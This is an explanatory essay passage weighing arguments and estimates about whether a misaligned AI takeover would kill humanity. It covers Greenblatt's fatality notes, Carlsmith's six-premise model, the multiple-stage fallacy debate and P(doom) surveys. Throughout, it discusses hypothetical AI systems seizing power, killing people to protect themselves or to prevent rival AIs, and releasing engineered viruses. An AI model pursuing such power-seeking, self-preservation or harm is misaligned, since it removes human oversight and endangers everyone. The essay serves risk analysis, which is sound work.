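The AI might also kill people to protect itself. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all for signs of a new project. But one commenter points out that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with that person's body. This motive is therefore strongest soon after a takeover, before the AI is able to run that many guards.

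Many people could also die while the AI is taking control. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is weak, because a weak AI would have more trouble winning without killing people. Failed attempts by other AIs might also kill many. In the paper's forum discussion, one reader argues that an AI only slightly stronger than humanity would do best to release an engineered virus once it had enough robots. Human coups often involve little killing, but their leaders need people to rule, and an AI would not. Greenblatt replies that an AI could gain power gradually, and that mass killing along the way might only provoke a stronger response.

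Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is a conflict between AIs. If several AIs were competing for the same resources, one that expanded a few days faster might end up with a much larger share. Any AI that slowed down to spare people would then risk losing out to the others, even if sparing people would take almost nothing from the AIs as a group.

Finally, an AI might actively want people dead or changed. Because its training constantly involves humans, it could develop strange preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely but possible.

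### What sparing people would cost

Some optimists say that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), where he works out how much sunlight Earth uses. Earth's radius R is about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and its distance d from the Sun is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of radius d, and Earth blocks a disc of radius R, so its share is:

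πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Keeping people alive without the rest of nature could take much less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food with sunlight would take considerably more, because plants capture only a little of the light they receive.

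Greenblatt thinks the AI would lose resources by keeping people alive, mainly because it would have to expand its industry on Earth more slowly or more carefully. The universe is expanding, so the longer the AI waits, the fewer distant galaxies it can ever reach. He expects a delay of probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year, which would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Protecting Earth's environment as well would increase the loss, though still probably to less than a billionth. If the AI scanned people's brains and ran them as software, the loss might fall to about a trillionth.

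### Whether an AI would pay it

Yudkowsky accepts that sparing people would take only a tiny fraction of an AI's resources, but he denies that this makes them safe. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had a fortune of about $170 billion. The same fraction of that is $77, and he won't give a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it, since he would rather spend it on something he wants. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that didn't care about people would likewise have no reason to give up even a tiny fraction of its resources for them.

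Christiano thinks that an AI would probably care a little about humans, and that this could be enough for them to survive. People spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's yearly income, or about $100, on protecting the environment, avoiding harm to strangers, and honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's preferences were as messy as ours, some small part of them could favour letting people live. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify great confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all.

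Soares thinks it would be almost as hard to make an AI care slightly about people as to align it completely. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also calls it unlikely that an AI would care about us "even a small amount". Soares finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but such an AI might replace us with a version it liked better. Similarly, people who love nature might redesign wild animals so that they no longer suffered, if they had the power.

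Whether this slight care would save us depends largely on its form. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. If sparing people meant giving up a billionth of those galaxies, the AI would lose four. At 100 billion stars each, that is 400 billion stars, or 50 for every person alive. An AI that simply added up the value of people and stars would spare us only if it valued each person more than 50 stars. If it had to give up only a trillionth of the galaxies, it would have to value 20 people more than one star.

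A reader of Greenblatt's notes illustrates this objection with someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. That person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the money on apples. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of care, a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large those resources turn out to be. He thinks most people have it, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The reader doubts that an AI produced by reinforcement learning would reason this way.

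So the two sides largely agree about how much an AI would give up by keeping people alive. Greenblatt also agrees with Soares that an all-powerful AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them. They disagree about whether an AI whose goals had gone badly wrong would still have some concern for the people who already exist, and whether that concern would outweigh what it could do with a few more galaxies.

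The main evidence that an AI might have such concern is that humans have it, although nobody designed them to. Training on human writing might pass some of it on. One commenter under Soares's post suggests that an AI might pick up a general respect for other minds without being especially fond of humans. Such an AI would leave existing people alone, though it wouldn't create people if there were none. But humans are only one example, and they evolved under conditions very different from AI training. If training easily produced real concern for people, developers could presumably strengthen it, and alignment would be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

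The reader who gave the fruit example also points out that if tiny preferences matter, tiny harmful ones do too. An AI might slightly prefer to make Earth beautiful, or to fill it with some other intelligent life, and either preference could be fatal to us. Greenblatt answers that the AI could do what it liked with the planet and still keep people alive using few resources.

The argument that a takeover would certainly kill everyone therefore depends on a strong claim, that the AI would have almost no concern for living people. Nobody has shown this, but the hope that people would survive also depends on a guess about AI minds that don't yet exist.

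### Whether people could pay their way

An AI might find people worth keeping while it still needed workers, but probably not after it had good robots. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this doesn't protect the weaker side if the stronger one can take its land. When cars became common, horses could still pull carts, but many weren't worth the cost of their hay. Similarly, people would be safe only if they could use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce with it.

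An AI might also keep people alive because someone else would reward it for doing so. If it expected to meet aliens, it might keep people, or scans of their brains, in case the aliens cared about them and had something to trade. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell stored minds in this way. Greenblatt and Christiano also consider stranger bargains, in which the AI never meets the other party. The AI might reason that distant civilisations, or someone testing it in a simulation, would reward AIs that spared their makers. Soares has yet to see an argument of this kind that makes sense to him.

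Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from its own preferences or from trade. One reader of his notes, who accepts much of the reasoning, puts the chance at no more than 10 to 15%. That reader assigns about 1% to the AI's own preferences, 1% to bargains with humans who had solved alignment in other branches of a quantum multiverse, and 5 to 10% to trade with aliens. They can disagree this much because no experiment has yet measured any of these probabilities.

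### Estimates of the deaths

Greenblatt's figures assume that misaligned AIs have already taken effectively all power. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

His estimate for industrial expansion starts with the 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, perhaps because the AI was impatient, was competing with other AIs, or never got round to acting on it. This gives:

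0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

He then raises the chance of survival slightly, because the AI might care a great deal or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He adds two other causes.

| Cause | Large-scale death | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
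| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

Altogether, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people who die is:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

The 50% figure for expected deaths is an average over outcomes that range from almost no deaths to extinction, so it doesn't mean that half the population is likely to die. It differs from the chance that most people die, which the notes don't give. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, Greenblatt put that chance at about 40%, with a 20% chance that more than 99% of people die. Christiano gives about a 50% chance that a takeover kills billions.

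Greenblatt also uses "death" more broadly than usual. He includes cases in which the AI turns people into very different people against their will, or scans them into computers without their consent. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it kills everyone, in this sense, within 300 years. His estimate of the chance that every human literally dies must therefore be somewhat lower than 25%, or about 25% if he gives these cases almost no weight.

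John Clark Levin, in a 2026 reply on LessWrong, expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. He thinks a takeover would probably kill either few people or nearly everyone. If industry began to boil the oceans, people would fight back, and the AI would have to exterminate them or lose. Hospitals, armies and power grids protect people well until they fail, after which deaths can rise suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

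Levin is probably right that events would be unlikely to stop at a long war with half of humanity dead. But Greenblatt assumes that the AI has already taken complete control, and human resistance would matter less to such an AI. It could move people out of the way before it ruined their surroundings. Levin also expects a rogue AI to behave irrationally, and perhaps with deliberate malice. The incidents of 2026 showed plenty of bad reasoning but little sign of malice.

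*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) groups events that kill all humans with events that kill almost all of them. That makes sense for a study of disasters to avoid, but an estimate for the combined group will overstate the chance of extinction, because the last survivors would be the hardest to kill.

### What survival might be like

An AI that cared only slightly about people might do only the minimum needed for their survival. Greenblatt notes that it could boil the oceans and still keep people alive in a shelter. It might preserve them as software, or keep them in something like a zoo. Some outcomes could be worse than death, for example if the AI threatened to harm people unless others who cared about them met its demands.

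*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives reasons to expect something more pleasant. Farm animals suffer because people get meat and milk from them as cheaply as possible. A superintelligence would need nothing from us, so it would not have that reason to mistreat us. If it cared enough to keep people alive, it could also use its advanced technology to give them excellent lives using few extra resources. These people might be healthier, richer and longer-lived than anyone today.

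Humans who survived would still have no power to change their situation. The AI would decide how much matter and energy they got, which would limit how many people could live, how long their civilisation could last, and how far they could improve their own minds. The AI would use almost everything else within reach for its own purposes. One commenter doubts that this outcome is likely, because how much the AI valued people would have to fall within a narrow range, enough that it wouldn't let them die out but not enough that it would give them a real share of power.

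The essay's author concedes in the comments that an especially stingy AI could let everyone alive at the time of the takeover die, then recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

Soares says he isn't arguing with high confidence that humanity gets no future at all, since people might continue on an asteroid converted into a computer, or in an alien zoo. A commenter objected that if he believes this, it is misleading to tell people that they will die, since most care more about their own lives and families than about distant galaxies. Soares replied that if an AI destroyed your body and those of everyone you love, you would call that death, even if someone might later bring you back. He thinks it unlikely that people would simply go on living in the solar system, powerless.

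## How likely the whole sequence is

Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction assumes that AI has already taken control of the world. To find the overall chance that everyone dies, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely each earlier step is and combine the estimates. The best-known attempt, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), sets out six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

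### Six premises and 5%

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that beat the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans, using a fairly accurate idea of what they could gain from power over people. An AI could meet this description without being a superintelligence.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability of everything so far |
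|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AIs | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AIs in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
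| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he should perhaps add a percentage point or two for routes to disaster that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He thought two of the premises were less likely than not. He expected it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power in unintended ways. But it might be much easier to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many faults. He also saw a very big difference between $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, and the loss of all human power.

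The product depends heavily on these two numbers. It would be 21% if both were 80% instead of 40%, and 1.3% if both were 20%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, he got results from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

What Carlsmith calls an existential catastrophe drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be, but people might survive it. If we replace his last premise with Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, the chance that everyone dies is about 1.4% (0.054 × 0.25). Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe also allows for a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build such AIs by 2070. Someone who is sure that companies will be able to, but otherwise agrees with him, should put the chance of catastrophe at 7.9% (0.0514 ÷ 0.65).

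### Whether multiplying drives the answer down

Yudkowsky has argued that people can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into many stages, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) describes his example, Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. But a candidate who has passed five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance of passing the sixth should be well above 50%. If Trump's chances had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the product would have been about 14%.

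Nate Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people choose moderate probabilities because they like to sound reasonably uncertain. With a 50% chance at each step, three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the choice of method.

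Carlsmith had foreseen the problem and included a version with only three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, but this is a weak test because he already knew his earlier answer and was trying to be consistent. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. His quick guesses for all six premises came to 69%, and he took the lower figure as a sign that he had made the mistake himself. The number of stages explains very little of the difference between 5% and 77%, which comes mainly from the two men's disagreement about AI.

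Soares also thinks that anyone who multiplies the steps to catastrophe should multiply the steps to survival too. Suppose that to survive until 2070, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it. A cautious person might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which would make the probability of survival only 22.5%. Soares says these aren't his own numbers, but they show that moderate-sounding guesses can lead to either conclusion.

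The multiplication itself is correct. For any three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying conditional probabilities goes wrong if a forecaster doesn't really imagine the earlier events having happened, or treats a condition as necessary when it isn't. Both lists include conditions that aren't necessary. Researchers might build a dangerous AI out of curiosity, without the strong incentives that Carlsmith's second premise requires. In Soares's example, humanity wouldn't need 20 years if alignment turned out to be trivial.

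Carlsmith also points out that some events do need many things to happen, and that a forecaster who goes straight to the conclusion can overlook them. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues that listing many ways for something to happen can make it seem too likely. If someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 40%. If the true chance of each is 1%, the total is less than 10%. Each step in the argument for extinction could fail, so a forecaster has good reason to consider the steps separately, provided that they raise the probability of later steps when success at earlier ones would be evidence for them.

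### Asking how humanity could survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what could save us. They describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
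- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy us.

Humanity needs only one of these to work. To calculate the chance of doom, Cappelen and colleagues estimate how likely each is to work if the ones before it have failed, and multiply the chances of failure. They give several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
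|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because they see serious difficulties with all four possibilities and think the strong optimist is far too confident. Even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus happens can keep the risk below 5% only by giving alignment or oversight a more than 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens.

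This approach makes it harder for sceptics to criticise the argument for doom without saying how they expect things to go well. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) calls it refreshing that decision-makers would begin by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then look for ways out. But starting from that assumption is not evidence that it is true. The new framing also doesn't answer Soares's complaint, because doom still requires four failures in a row, and an undecided forecaster who gives each failure a 50% chance still gets a low probability of doom.

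The 5% also measures something different from Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and a severe loss of personal autonomy as doom, and they consider the next few thousand years. Small risks add up over such a long period. A 0.1% chance of disaster each year would come to about 5% over 50 years but 86% over 2,000. In a reply to critics, they again stress that alignment has to last for thousands of years. Someone could therefore accept their warning and still think extinction this century is very unlikely.

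### What people have estimated

People often call their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe "P(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that doom can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard way to calculate P(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Yudkowsky at almost 100%, but they weren't all answering the same question, so comparing their estimates can mislead.

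Wording matters in surveys too. In AI Impacts' survey of late 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the difference must come from the wording or from who answered. AI Impacts also asked about the long-run effects of AI, assuming it had already reached human level. The median chance of "extremely bad" effects, with extinction given as an example, was 5%. Researchers could have counted a permanent dictatorship as well, so this isn't an estimate of extinction alone.

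In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about human extinction and catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the institute defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so these figures may be out of date.

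Recent warnings cover much shorter periods. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, CBS News reports. Hinton told the BBC that month that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Max Tegmark of MIT gave CBS News a much higher figure, but it was for the chance of losing control if companies race without any limits to build billions of superintelligent robots.

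| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction | 2100 | None | 3% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | None | None | 5% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run effects | None | Human-level AI exists | 5% |
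| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 5%, later over 10% |
| Hinton, 2026 | Extinction | About 2036 | None | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | About 2036 | None | Over 10% |
| Tegmark, 2026 | Loss of control | Next few decades | Unlimited race | Well over 50% |
| MIRI's research leaders, 2025 | Extinction | None | Governments don't respond aggressively soon | Over 90% |

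An unconditional estimate accounts for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence in the period it covers. If Hubinger thought there was a 50% chance of one within the decade, and that no weaker AI could kill everyone, his 10% would imply at least a 20% chance of extinction if one were built. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far away can give a very low figure for the next ten years and still agree with him about how dangerous it would be.

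No one has a record of accuracy on this question. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, and no one would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction. Experts know more about the technology, but those who study extinction were often already worried about it. Carlsmith says this is true of him and most of the people he discusses the risk with.

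These numbers can help someone check whether their beliefs are consistent, and help two people find the step they need to discuss, but they can't establish that the risk is 5% rather than 2% or 15%.

### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of opinion. Some experts see AI as a tool that people will control. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that the risk of catastrophe is exaggerated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that could escape control, and expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation.

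Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents were much more divided about particular steps in the argument. Forty-two per cent thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far off to worry about, 37% thought that future AIs would be tools without their own goals, and 35% thought that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly.

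Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the familiarity may be a result of their concern. The relationship is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field also had participants read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a news article that didn't mention extinction, and their opinions barely changed. One short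 passage doesn't teach much, but this result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew more.

Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The survey is therefore better evidence about how beliefs correlate than about how many experts hold them.

### What separates 1%, 10% and 95%

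Three imaginary forecasters could disagree as follows about extinction from a misaligned superintelligence. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Forecaster at 1% | Forecaster at 10% | Forecaster at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence this century | 70% | 80% | 99% |
| Its goals are wrong and nobody corrects them in time | 20% | 40% | 99% |
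| It tries to take control | 50% | 70% | 99% |
| It succeeds | 40% | 70% | 99% |
| Everyone dies | 35% | 65% | 99% |
| **All five steps** | **1%** | **10%** | **95%** |

The forecasters at 1% and 10% differ by at most a factor of two on each step, and those disagreements could easily come from temperament. The forecaster at 95% has to believe that every step is almost certain.

Yudkowsky and Soares can be this confident because their views on training and on the power of a superintelligence, if true, make most of the steps very likely. If either view is false, several of those probabilities fall at once. For example, better alignment would make an AI less likely to have the wrong goals, less likely to seize power, and more likely to spare people if it did seize power.

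Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about whether people would get a useful warning. Soares thinks that few AIs would be strong enough to do $1 trillion of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so such a disaster probably won't come first. Even if it did, he expects little would change, just as he didn't expect governments to ban even the riskiest virus research after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith points out that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, provoked a strong reaction. He imagines an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone stops it, and thinks this could lead to worldwide bans on research. Soares accepts that a disaster like that might be enough, but doubts that one will happen. The pauses after the AI incidents of 2026 were mostly short, which fits Soares's view, but the damage was tiny by comparison, so those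 incidents don't settle the disagreement.

Someone who is certain that misaligned AI will take control can still think extinction unlikely, because the last step, from takeover to extinction, might not happen. Greenblatt gives that step a 25% chance, so a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 95% must think his figure is far too low.
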